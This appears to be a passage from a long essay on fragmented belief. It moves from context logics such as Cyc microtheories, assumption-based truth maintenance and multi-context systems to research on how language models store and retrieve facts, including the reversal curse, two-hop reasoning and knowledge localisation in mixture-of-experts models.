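McCarthy uses the word "lifting" for carrying a statement from one context to another. Suppose the US Air Force and General Electric both keep databases of jet engine prices, but make different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. One might list an engine at 5 million dollars and the other at 4 million (invented figures) without either being wrong. A program that has to check whether the Air Force's prices are up to date can't just compare the numbers. McCarthy solves this by adding a third context, where a statement can specify what a price includes, and rules that translate the entries of both databases into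 it.

Lifting can also change the sentence, because each assumption that the new context lacks becomes a condition in it. Lenat imagines an infantry context in which people are male by default and which contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". In a military context without that default, the rule becomes "almost every man over 30 has a wife". In a context that also isn't military, it becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

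Cyc's contexts are called microtheories. Cycorp's *Microtheory* defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. Each assertion is in exactly one microtheory, but the same sentence can occur in several. A specialised microtheory inherits the contents of more general ones, except where its own entries override them. *Microtheories* explains that such a system can have both P and not-P available, though not at the same moment in its reasoning. Cyc requires consistency within each microtheory but not across all of them. Copeland writes that when Cyc detects two conflicting assertions, it goes back to the premises behind them and rejects one if it can, relying partly on what the people who entered the premises said about how reliable those premises were.

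This arrangement resembles Bendaña and Mandelbaum's picture of a fragmented mind, but in Cyc people decided where the boundaries went, and Lenat describes the trouble this caused. Lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases of it. Someone could assert "P implies Q" in one context and P in another, ask about Q from a third, and get no answer because one or both premises could not be imported. Stalnaker had described the same failure in people. A correct fact filed in the wrong microtheory could also produce a wrong answer or none.

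Larger contexts required less lifting than smaller ones but brought back more irrelevant rules and hidden assumptions. By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed locating each assertion in a space of twelve dimensions, such as time, place, culture and topic.

### Several sets of assumptions side by side

A microtheory's author has to decide in advance which assertions belong together. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a program that determines this while running. A TMS, or truth maintenance system, records which conclusions depend on which premises. Earlier versions marked every statement as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed) and kept the "in" statements consistent, so a problem solver could examine only one consistent set of statements at a time. De Kleer's version labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows.

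One of de Kleer's examples works equally well with the office assistant's documents. Let A be the assumption that the York letterhead is current, and C the assumption that the Leeds train note is current and shows where the head office is. The labels are as follows.

| Statement | Label at first | Label after adding "the firm has one head office" |
|---|---|---|
| The head office is in York | {A} | {A} |
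| The head office is in Leeds | {C} | {C} |
| Both papers are current | {A, C} | Empty |

The added statement makes A and C incompatible. The program records the set {A, C} as a "nogood" and removes it from every label, so the third statement no longer follows from any consistent set of assumptions. The first two are unaffected because neither depends on both A and C. The program determines whether a statement holds under a given set of assumptions by checking whether that set contains one of the sets in the statement's label. It doesn't have to list all the possible contexts, which may number 2ⁿ for n assumptions.

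De Kleer developed the method partly for finding faults in electronic circuits, where an engineer needs to compare several explanations. It is less suited to tasks that need only one solution, and it doesn't select between York and Leeds. But the two views share one set of records, so when an inconsistency is discovered, the system updates every label it affects. A system can therefore keep contradictory possibilities without being fragmented, as long as it revises them together.

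### Contexts joined by bridge rules

Cyc's microtheories share one formal language, and so do de Kleer's labels. An organisation's databases and expert systems often don't, and may have different owners. Brewka and Eiter's *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (2007) proposed a framework that lets each source keep its own logic and specifies only what passes between sources.

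A multi-context system is a list of contexts, M = (C₁, …, Cₙ). Each context Cᵢ consists of a logic Lᵢ, a knowledge base kbᵢ and a set of bridge rules brᵢ. The logic includes a function ACCᵢ, which takes a knowledge base and returns the sets of beliefs that are acceptable given that knowledge base. There may be more than one such set. For instance, a rule that a patient needs either a strong or a weak antibiotic can make two sets acceptable.

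A bridge rule adds a statement to one context depending on what other contexts hold:

(k : s) ← (c₁ : p₁), …, (cⱼ : pⱼ), not (cⱼ₊₁ : pⱼ₊₁), …, not (cₘ : pₘ)

This rule adds s to context k if every context listed before the first "not" contains its paired statement and no context listed after it does. Here "not" means that the statement is absent from the context, which is weaker than the context containing its negation.

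A belief state S = (S₁, …, Sₙ) contains one belief set for each context. It is an equilibrium if, for every context i,

Sᵢ ∈ ACCᵢ(kbᵢ ∪ {s : a bridge rule of Cᵢ that applies in S adds s}).

To test a proposed belief state, one finds the bridge rules whose conditions it meets and adds their statements to the knowledge bases. The state is an equilibrium if the belief set it assigns to each context is then acceptable in that context. *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011) describes equilibria as belief states that reproduce themselves when the bridge rules are applied. A multi-context system with no equilibrium is inconsistent.

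### Two rules with no equilibrium

Suppose context 1 is the assistant's file of notes and context 2 is a log of entries that need replacing. Let a be the note "the head office is in Leeds" and b the log entry "the Leeds note is out of date". The software restores the note from a backup unless the log lists it as out of date, and the log lists it as out of date if the file contains it:

Rule 1: (1 : a) ← not (2 : b)

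Rule 2: (2 : b) ← (1 : a)

Both knowledge bases start empty, and each context accepts exactly the statements put into it. Context 1 is consistent by itself with or without a, and context 2 is consistent by itself with or without b. Because a and b are the only statements involved, there are four possible belief states.

| Proposed state (context 1, context 2) | Does rule 1 apply? | Does rule 2 apply? | What the contexts then accept |
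|---|---|---|---|
| ({ }, { }) | Yes, b is absent | No, a is absent | ({a}, { }) |
| ({a}, { }) | Yes, b is absent | Yes, a is present | ({a}, {b}) |
| ({a}, {b}) | No, b is present | Yes, a is present | ({ }, {b}) |
| ({ }, {b}) | No, b is present | No, a is absent | ({ }, { }) |

There is no equilibrium, because no row has the same entry in the first and last columns. Software that applied both rules repeatedly would cycle through the four states in order, restoring the note, marking it, removing it and clearing the mark. An administrator who inspected either file would find nothing wrong, because the inconsistency comes from the connections between the files.

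### Finding the faulty connections

*Finding Explanations of Inconsistency in Multi-Context Systems* (Eiter, Fink and colleagues, 2012) looks for repairs only in the bridge rules and leaves the contexts unchanged, since the people who connect the sources often have no right to change the data. A diagnosis is a pair of sets of bridge rules, (D₁, D₂). Deleting the rules in D₁ and adding the rules in D₂ without their conditions gives the system an equilibrium. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a diagnosis. The two-rule example has four minimal diagnoses.

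| Repair | Resulting equilibrium | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 | ({ }, { }) | The software never restores the note |
| Delete rule 2 | ({a}, { }) | The note stays and the log is empty |
| Make rule 1 unconditional | ({a}, {b}) | The note stays although the log lists it as out of date |
| Make rule 2 unconditional | ({ }, {b}) | The log always lists the note as out of date, so the software never restores it |

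Each repair makes a different one of the four states an equilibrium, and the formalism provides no basis for choosing among them. Someone who knows that the firm has moved to York would choose the first or the last.

Eiter and colleagues also define an explanation of inconsistency, again as a pair of sets of rules, (E₁, E₂). The rules in E₁ cause an inconsistency whatever other rules of the system are present. As long as E₁ stays in place, only making at least one rule in E₂ unconditional can remove the inconsistency. The example has one minimal explanation, in which both sets contain both rules. According to *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management*, the definitions use pairs because a bridge rule can either fire when it should not or fail to fire when it should.

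Eiter and colleagues prove that the minimal diagnoses, taken together, involve the same rules as the minimal explanations, and that each collection can be calculated from the other. Each diagnosis or explanation is a pair of rule sets, and a minimal explanation contains just enough rules to overlap with every diagnosis in the matching half of the pair. An engineer looking for the fault can therefore ignore any rule that appears in neither collection.

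The main example shows why choosing a repair can need expert judgement. A hospital connects a patient database, a laboratory database, a classification of diseases and a program that recommends treatment. The patient is allergic to strong antibiotics. An X-ray shows pneumonia and a blood test finds a marker, and the classification uses these results to infer a severe form of the disease. The treatment program then requires strong antibiotics but isn't allowed to give them because of the allergy, so the system has no equilibrium.

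There are four minimal diagnoses here too. Deleting the rule that passes on the X-ray result restores consistency but leaves the patient untreated. Deleting the rule that links the severe form to strong drugs makes the program recommend a weak antibiotic. Making the permission unconditional gives the patient the drug that causes the allergy. The fourth diagnosis deletes the rule that reports the blood marker. Eiter and colleagues conclude that a doctor has to choose. In *Preference-Based Inconsistency Management in Multi-Context Systems*, Eiter and Weinzierl let designers make this choice in advance by ranking diagnoses, and they prove that preferred diagnoses have the same computational complexity as ordinary minimal ones.

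### The cost of checking

To find out whether a system has an equilibrium, a program only needs to try combinations of the statements that appear in the conditions of bridge rules. With k such statements, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations to try, which is 4 in the two-rule example and more than a billion if k is 30. The rest of each context's contents matter only when that context checks a combination.

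Eiter and colleagues relate the difficulty of analysing the whole system to the difficulty of reasoning within its contexts. If each context can check a combination in polynomial time, then deciding whether an equilibrium exists and deciding whether a given pair of rule sets is a diagnosis are both in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Recognising an explanation is in the complementary class, coNP, because it requires ruling out every equilibrium. Recognising a minimal diagnosis or a minimal explanation combines an NP question with a coNP question. If reasoning within the contexts needs polynomial space or exponential time, all of these tasks stay in the same class as the contexts, so the bridge rules add relatively little difficulty.

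Dividing the system reduces the work, because if no bridge rule connects two groups of contexts, a program can look for equilibria, diagnoses and explanations in each group separately. In the example with 30 statements, two unconnected groups of 15 would need at most 65,536 checks in total. Connecting stores therefore makes their consistency much harder to verify.

### Equilibrium and unified belief

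An equilibrium can include a disagreement. Suppose one context contains the note that the head office is in Leeds, another contains the York letterhead, and no bridge rule joins them. Each context accepts its own contents, so the state ({Leeds}, {York}) is an equilibrium and remains one until somebody edits a file. Eiter and colleagues assume that every context is consistent without bridge rules, so in their framework deleting all the bridge rules always restores consistency, even if the contexts disagree.

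Connecting the two contexts does not by itself settle the disagreement. Suppose an engineer adds a bridge rule that copies York from the index into the notes, and the notes' logic allows each firm only one head office. Bridge rules of this kind can add statements but can't delete them, so the notes now have both Leeds and York. No belief set is acceptable for the notes, and the system has no equilibrium. The only minimal diagnosis is to remove the new rule, which brings the disagreement back. To get York in both places, the engineer has to change the contents of the notes as well as their connections, replacing the fixed entry "Leeds" with a rule that adds Leeds unless the index holds York.

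Agreement between contexts can also be misleading. If the notes copy the address from the index and the index copies it from the notes, ({Leeds}, {Leeds}) is an equilibrium even when neither knowledge base contains an address, because each context's belief supports the other's. The state in which both belief sets are empty is also an equilibrium. A stricter definition, the grounded equilibrium, excludes the circular case and leaves only the empty one. As *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) explains, a system whose bridge rules contain no "not" has exactly one grounded equilibrium, which gives each context the smallest set of beliefs that satisfies its knowledge base and rules.

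The bridge rules are better evidence of unity than the equilibria, because they determine where a correction can spread. Eiter and colleagues define a splitting set as a group of contexts whose bridge rules refer only to contexts within the group. If the remaining contexts also form a splitting set, neither group can affect the other, so the system contains at least two fragments. If information passes only from the index to the notes, correcting the index may change the notes, but correcting the notes never changes the index. A rule may carry addresses but not telephone numbers, so the same two contexts can be unified on one subject and fragmented on another.

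### Contexts and language models

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists contexts among sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. People usually leave part of the context unstated when they communicate, and Lenat and Marcus argue that a language model trained on such text can confuse different contexts. They want a system to reason both within contexts and about them, for instance to work out where a conclusion applies, and to keep dated earlier versions of its model of the world instead of overwriting them. They argue that this will require combining language models with a formal reasoning system such as Cyc.

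In the office assistant, retrieval works somewhat like a bridge rule from the index to the model's input. But unlike a bridge rule, which depends only on what the contexts hold, retrieval also depends on how the user words the question, and the model can still contradict the retrieved text in its answer.

The notes and the index would be fairly easy to describe as contexts, even though their contents keep changing. In *Inconsistency Management in Reactive Multi-context Systems*, Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues extend the framework to sources with continuous input, replacing the single equilibrium with a sequence of equilibria over time. The weights are much harder to describe as contexts. A bridge rule has to refer to a particular statement, and the definition of equilibrium needs a function that specifies which sets of statements a context accepts. A trained network comes with neither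 a list of statements nor such a function. To treat its weights as one context or several, researchers would first have to find out what information the weights contain and whether different parts of the network store it separately.

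## Separation of knowledge inside a single network

A language model with no index, notes or attached modules stores all its knowledge in its weights, but it can still answer one question correctly and fail on another that depends on the same fact. The network may contain contradictory information, in which case it should reliably give incompatible answers in different contexts. It may instead contain the right information but fail to retrieve it for some questions, and then its wrong answers should look like guesses.

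### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that feed-forward layers, unlike attention layers, process information only at a single token's position. Each layer adds its output to the representation it received and passes the sum to the next layer.

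Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers in 2021 as key-value memories. In simplified form, such a layer computes

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the representation at one position, kᵢ (the key) is the pattern to which unit i responds, vᵢ (the value) is what the unit adds when it responds, and f is a fixed function whose output is zero or close to it when x matches kᵢ poorly. Suppose the office assistant's model is given "The firm's head office is in", with the firm's actual name in place of "the firm". Attention gathers the words of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers respond to the name there and add information associated with it, including Leeds. Attention in later blocks carries this information to the word "in", where the network converts it into a high probability for "Leeds".

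This kind of lookup runs only from key to value, and it happens at a particular depth in the network. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that transformers store a fact mostly in the feed-forward layers of a few neighbouring blocks.

### Learning a relation in one direction

Suppose the training text often states that Russ's spouse is Hay but never mentions the couple in the opposite order. A model may then answer "Hay" when asked whom Russ married but fail when asked whom Hay married. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. Balesni and colleagues note that researchers have since observed it in models pretrained on natural or synthetic text and in models fine-tuned on invented facts.

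The usual summary is that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this can mislead, because swapping the two names does not always produce a valid inference. In its more careful version of the test, a model is trained on a fact ARB, where R is a relation, and must then predict A from B under the inverse relation, R⁻¹. This test works well for marriage but not for the location of a head office, since many firms have head offices in Leeds and a model that names a different one has made no mistake.

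Much of the asymmetry comes from how models learn. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" raises the probability of "Hay" after "Russ's spouse is", but it never requires the network to predict "Russ" from "Hay". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tests this explanation against the alternative that models don't understand inverse relations. It uses controlled experiments on facts from a knowledge graph, a collection of entities linked by named relations. The results rule out the alternative and suggest that word order is the cause. When the training data included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical.

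The reversal curse is a failure of access. Nothing in the training text gave Hay a different spouse, so a wrong name in the answer is probably a guess. We would have reason to suspect a conflicting entry only if the network gave the same wrong name under many different wordings of the question. Elga and Rayo's Jack fails in a similar way when he can't name the person in 23-H. But Jack presumably has a record that he can't find from the apartment number, while the network may have no association leading from Hay to Russ at all. If training in both orders works by adding that second association, the network has two copies of one fact, and a later correction might change only one of them.

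### Combining two facts

"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question. To answer it, a model has to identify Russ's spouse, Hay, and then find Hay's birthplace. A model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) can put "Hay" into its context and use it for the second lookup. A model that has to answer immediately must do both lookups internally.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 fictional couples. For 450 couples, the training data included both the separate facts and a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, with its answer, so the models could learn to combine them. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The models recalled these facts and did well on the two-hop questions about them when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning,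 all four scored at chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

One explanation is the order in which the facts are stored. If the network finds Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the computation has already passed the layer it needs. The second fact therefore has to be in a later layer than the first. This can't be the whole explanation, because facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, and the models' accuracy was far below 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation directly by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 on the first facts, layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and then all the layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. Nor did it improve when they added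 a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the bridge internally.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found another obstacle when they trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. Every fact appeared alone in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even when the first fact hadn't. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

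The lower layers worked properly. By layer 5 the network had formed a representation of the bridge, and late in training the researchers could usually replace it with a representation of the same entity from a different fact without making the answer wrong. The problem was in the upper layers. When a network learns "Hay was born in Showing" from text, the lower layers find Showing and the upper layers only turn it into an output word, so the upper layers aren't trained to find a birthplace from an internal representation of Hay. This may also explain why putting the facts in the right order didn't help Llama 3, since its layers 12 to 24 had learned the second facts from written names.

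The failure is only partial when the model already knows one of the two facts. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 only the first fact, for instance that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and relied on what the model already knew about Scala's creator. It recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. Combining them perfectly would have let it answer about 64 percent of the two-hop questions, but it answered roughly 20 percent. Using invented facts prevents a shortcut that real facts allow, since a model may have seen a real subject and answer together so often that it can skip the intermediate step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, address this by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have occurred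 together in training. Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

Newer models do much better. In September 2026, Subramani gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 24 multi-hop questions, told them to answer immediately, and checked that the software reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. Four of the questions identify a capital city in different ways but then require the same steps: find the airport that serves the city, count the letters in the surname of the inventor the airport is named after, and name the element with that atomic number.

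| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra almost certainly stores the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, but its accuracy fell from 62 to 20 percent when questions required that fact as an additional step. Subramani chose the small set of questions by hand, so the figures are better evidence that a limit exists than of exactly where it lies.

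Subramani suspects that Astra's improvement comes from looping. A looped transformer passes its representations through the same blocks more than once, as Raschka explains in a September 2026 article. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs its 22 blocks twice. If such a network identifies Hay in block 20 on the first pass, it can look up the birthplace in block 10 on the second. Zhang and colleagues found that a looped version of their small network could answer the kinds of two-hop question that the original could not. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. Raschka thinks it very likely is, but attributes most of the model's quality to better training methods and data.

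Smaller models still struggle to combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. All the facts were in the prompt, so this is closer to a failure to combine available facts and is not evidence of separate storage.

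The failures with facts learned in training fit Stalnaker's description of someone who believes P and "if P then Q" without believing Q. They show limited access, not contradiction, because the models state both facts correctly when asked separately and usually reach the right conclusion when they reason in writing. An access table for such a model would need one row for immediate answers and another for answers after written reasoning. Astra normally reasons before it answers, so its users will mostly see the second kind of answer.

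### Facts from separate documents

Training text often spreads related facts across documents. *EpiK-Eval* (2023) is a benchmark that tests whether language models combine such facts. It compares models trained on whole narratives with models trained on similar narratives cut into segments. In an invented example, one segment might say that Ann packed a lamp and another that she packed a rope, and the question might be how many things she packed. The models trained on segments performed significantly worse and made up more information. *EpiK-Eval* concludes that language models mostly keep "a disjoint knowledge state of training observations", and attributes this to a training objective that does too little to capture how different parts of the training text depend on each other.

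The models are from 2023, but Balesni and colleagues found a similar effect with Llama 3 8B. The model could answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, but did no better than chance when the facts were in separate documents. Without fine-tuning, it also had some success when the prompt contained both facts along with facts about ten other couples, probably because the model can attend to both facts directly in the prompt.

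A network may answer better after training on whole documents without having combined the facts in them. Suppose a document says that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one document, the network can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". It would then have a third association alongside the two facts. This would make the answer easier to retrieve, but if someone later corrected Hay's birthplace, the model might give the new city for Hay and the old one for Russ's spouse.

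The false statements in *EpiK-Eval* are harder to classify. A model that says Ann packed five things has contradicted its training text, but it may have guessed a plausible number rather than stored a false one. Asking the question again in different words would help to tell these cases apart, since a stored falsehood should recur more consistently than a guess.

### Knowing that bananas are yellow

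Two ways of using a fact can also rely on different mechanisms while agreeing in their answers. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic examined what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow".

The researchers found attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, that compare the banana directly with the colour in the question. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare the two colours, but found no clear evidence of this. "Concordance heads" respond when the colour suits the banana and push the model towards "Yes", while "discordance heads" respond when it doesn't and push towards "No". When the researchers strengthened an internal feature for red and weakened one for yellow in the yellow prompt,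 the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. Given "18+5=23?", the model recognised that 18 and 23 are 5 apart, apparently without first calculating 23.

Kamath and colleagues say this supports the view that models use distinct mechanisms to compute an answer and to validate one, though they call their account of the heads preliminary. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, goes further and says there is no connection between the mechanism for knowing that bananas are yellow and the one for confirming the statement. Anthropic's paper doesn't establish this, because the heads that check the statement read features for bananas and for colours, and the mechanism that produces "yellow" may well use some of the same features. To find out whether the two are separate in the sense that matters for belief, someone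 would have to change the colour the model gives for bananas and see whether its yes-or-no answers change too.

Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, compared the model to a book in which page five says the best food is pizza and page 17 says it is pasta. Batson considers it a mistake to ask what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!" The comparison fits the banana case poorly because the two pages disagree, whereas Claude's mechanisms both support the answer yellow. Pages also can't affect each other, so only a reader can draw inferences from one to the other. A network can draw some such inferences itself, as Llama 3 did when it combined a new fact about a fictional woman with an old one about Scala. Batson's comparison works better for a network whose training text contains both claims about the best food.

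### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, created training text of this kind for an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's writers believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its one writer believes, without naming the writer. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict their text.

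The articles the network generated were about as mixed as the encyclopedia: 31 percent were consistent with an author of type A, 33 percent with type B, and 36 percent only with an author who believed both sets of propositions. Within an article, the network represented the author's type. Andreas trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity, that identified the type with 98 percent accuracy from the activity at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

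This case involves contradictory content, unlike the reversal and two-hop failures. The network can produce a proposition in one article and its negation in another, and it reliably produces each in the right context. No designed module separates the two. The text so far determines which one the network produces, much as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton depended on whether he was thinking about the street or the railway.

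Andreas concludes that a network trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs of its own about the disputed propositions, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it models in a particular context. On this view, the articles are like McCarthy's two contexts for Holmes, which don't contradict each other. The network could have a single, consistent representation of which kinds of author say what. But that representation doesn't include which authors are right, so the network may give either answer to a question with no clues about the author.

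Real text is less tidy, and a model trained on it can contradict itself within a single document. Andreas quotes a passage in which a GPT-3 model was given an opening line whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and went on to say that she always made it for them as a child. Switching between authors doesn't easily explain a contradiction like this. Later training can also make one kind of author the default, as when developers train a model to answer as a helpful and honest assistant. That would make the model's answers more uniform but might not remove the other kinds of author from its weights, and a prompt written in another author's style might still bring them out.

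## Networks with expert modules and detachable memories

An ordinary transformer uses all its weights for every token, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it stores two pieces of knowledge separately. Other networks have parts that an engineer can switch off, swap or delete. These include expert modules, which each process only some of the tokens, and memories, which developers train or fill separately from the main network. If the network stops giving a correct answer when one of these parts is removed, the answer depended on that part.

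### How a router selects experts

In a mixture of experts, many small parallel blocks called experts replace a transformer's feed-forward layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. Developers can therefore add many more weights with little extra computation per token. Recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 use this design.

A router in each layer selects the experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the standard method. For a token whose representation is x, the router computes a score sᵢ for each expert i and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

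h = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and both sums run over the selected experts only. The weights gᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose one layer of the office assistant's network has four experts and selects two of them. A real expert outputs a long list of numbers, but this example uses only one, the amount by which the expert raises the score of "Leeds" as the next word.

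| Expert | Router score | Effect on "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 |

The router selects experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer adds 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × (−1) ≈ 1.9 to the score of "Leeds". If a user words the question differently, expert 3's router score might rise from 0.9 to 1.1. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, the weights become 0.71 and 0.29, and the layer adds 0.71 × 3 + 0.29 × 6 ≈ 3.9. A small difference in the router's input roughly doubles the layer's support for "Leeds", even though the experts haven't changed.

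Real networks allow far more such differences. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each. Each layer selects 8 of its experts for each token, so there are about 1.4 trillion possible selections per layer.

Nobody assigns subjects to expert modules, so despite their name they aren't obvious candidates for separate fragments of belief. An expert may also be of no use by itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested an older model, Qwen 1.5-MoE, which has shared experts that process every token and routed experts that the router selects. In its normal configuration, the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens for 85 percent of factual prompts. The figure was 3 percent with only the shared experts active, 0 with only the top routed expert, and 82 percent with the shared experts and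 the top routed expert together. Neither kind of expert worked as a self-contained store, although the two failures don't prove that the facts were missing, because switching off so much of a network could damage its handling of language in general.

### Questions answered correctly only in some languages

If different experts contribute different information, the same question might get a different answer when it takes a different route through the network. Translating the question is one way to change its route without changing its meaning. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, put 783 factual questions to two mixture-of-experts models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They asked each question in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on which of three collections it came from. One question was which species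 people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*).

| Result for a question | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every language | 9 | 6 |
| Right in some languages only | 482 | 419 |
| Wrong in every language | 292 | 358 |

GLM gave mixed results on 62 percent of the questions and Qwen on 54 percent. These shares depend heavily on the choice of questions, because most of the facts were obscure and a question asked in 42 languages has more chances of a mixed result than one asked in 12. Some of the inconsistency is noise, since a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. This happens more often in languages with little training text.

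Rewording a question within one language can have a similar effect. When Bandarkar and colleagues asked 250 of the questions in 11 English wordings each, GLM gave mixed results on 76 and Qwen on 125. An access table for these models would need rows for the language of a question and sometimes for its phrasing.

The mixed results let the researchers look for the experts on which a fact depends. For each question and language, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert over all the question and answer tokens, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language. They then looked for experts with reliably more weight in the languages where the model was right than where it was wrong. They excluded the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the form of the language, and the roughly 5 percent of experts that were prominent in many questions. The method found relevant experts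 for 381 of GLM's mixed questions and 325 of Qwen's, averaging about 20 experts per question for GLM and 17 for Qwen.

To check whether these experts mattered, the researchers switched them off by giving each one the lowest router score in its layer, so that other experts took its place. They then asked the question again in every language. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

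| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number, picked at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Across both models, turning off about 20 of some 6,000 experts eliminated more than 40 percent of the correct answers. Turning off experts identified for a different question did little more damage than turning off random ones, so the method had mostly found experts that matter for one fact rather than for factual questions in general. GLM could no longer answer 69 of the questions in any language, and Qwen could no longer answer 38. But Bandarkar and colleagues note that an expert may be necessary without storing the fact, because it could support another step in retrieving it.

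### Spare routes and failed access

More than half of the correct answers survived. The method may have missed some of the experts that mattered, but the network may also have more than one way of reaching an answer. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from wrong answers that became correct. Switching off the identified experts corrected 3.9 percent of GLM's wrong answers and 3.4 percent of Qwen's, compared with a typical variation of about 2 percent between runs. Switching off random experts had almost the same effect. In these cases the model seems to have reached the right answer by a new route, and Bandarkar and colleagues infer that correct answers can survive in the same way. They also found that correct answers were harder to remove when the model had been right in over 80 percent of the languages.

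A network's redundancy appears to depend on its design. Li and colleagues switched off the ten experts most important for geographical facts and measured how highly each model then ranked the right answer. The score fell by 43 percent in Qwen 1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers and shared experts, and by 76 percent in OLMoE, which has 16 layers and no shared experts.

A spare route could lead to a second copy of a fact, which a later correction might miss, or to the same copy as the main route. Switching experts off doesn't distinguish the two, because the model still gives the same answer in both cases.

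Suppose a model correctly answers *Homo habilis* in English but gets the same question wrong in Romanian. The answer is available from its weights, so the Romanian error looks like a failure of access. Bandarkar and colleagues cite earlier research that traces many such errors to the first and last layers, which convert between particular languages and the more language-neutral representations in the middle. Their own attempt at a repair fits this explanation. They raised the router scores of the identified experts in every language, which should have helped if the Romanian question had merely gone to the wrong experts, but it didn't. They suggest that the experts also needed information that the earlier layers had not produced for the Romanian question.

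Bandarkar and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong, so their counts don't distinguish wrong guesses from stable false answers. A stable false answer would be evidence of a conflicting belief.

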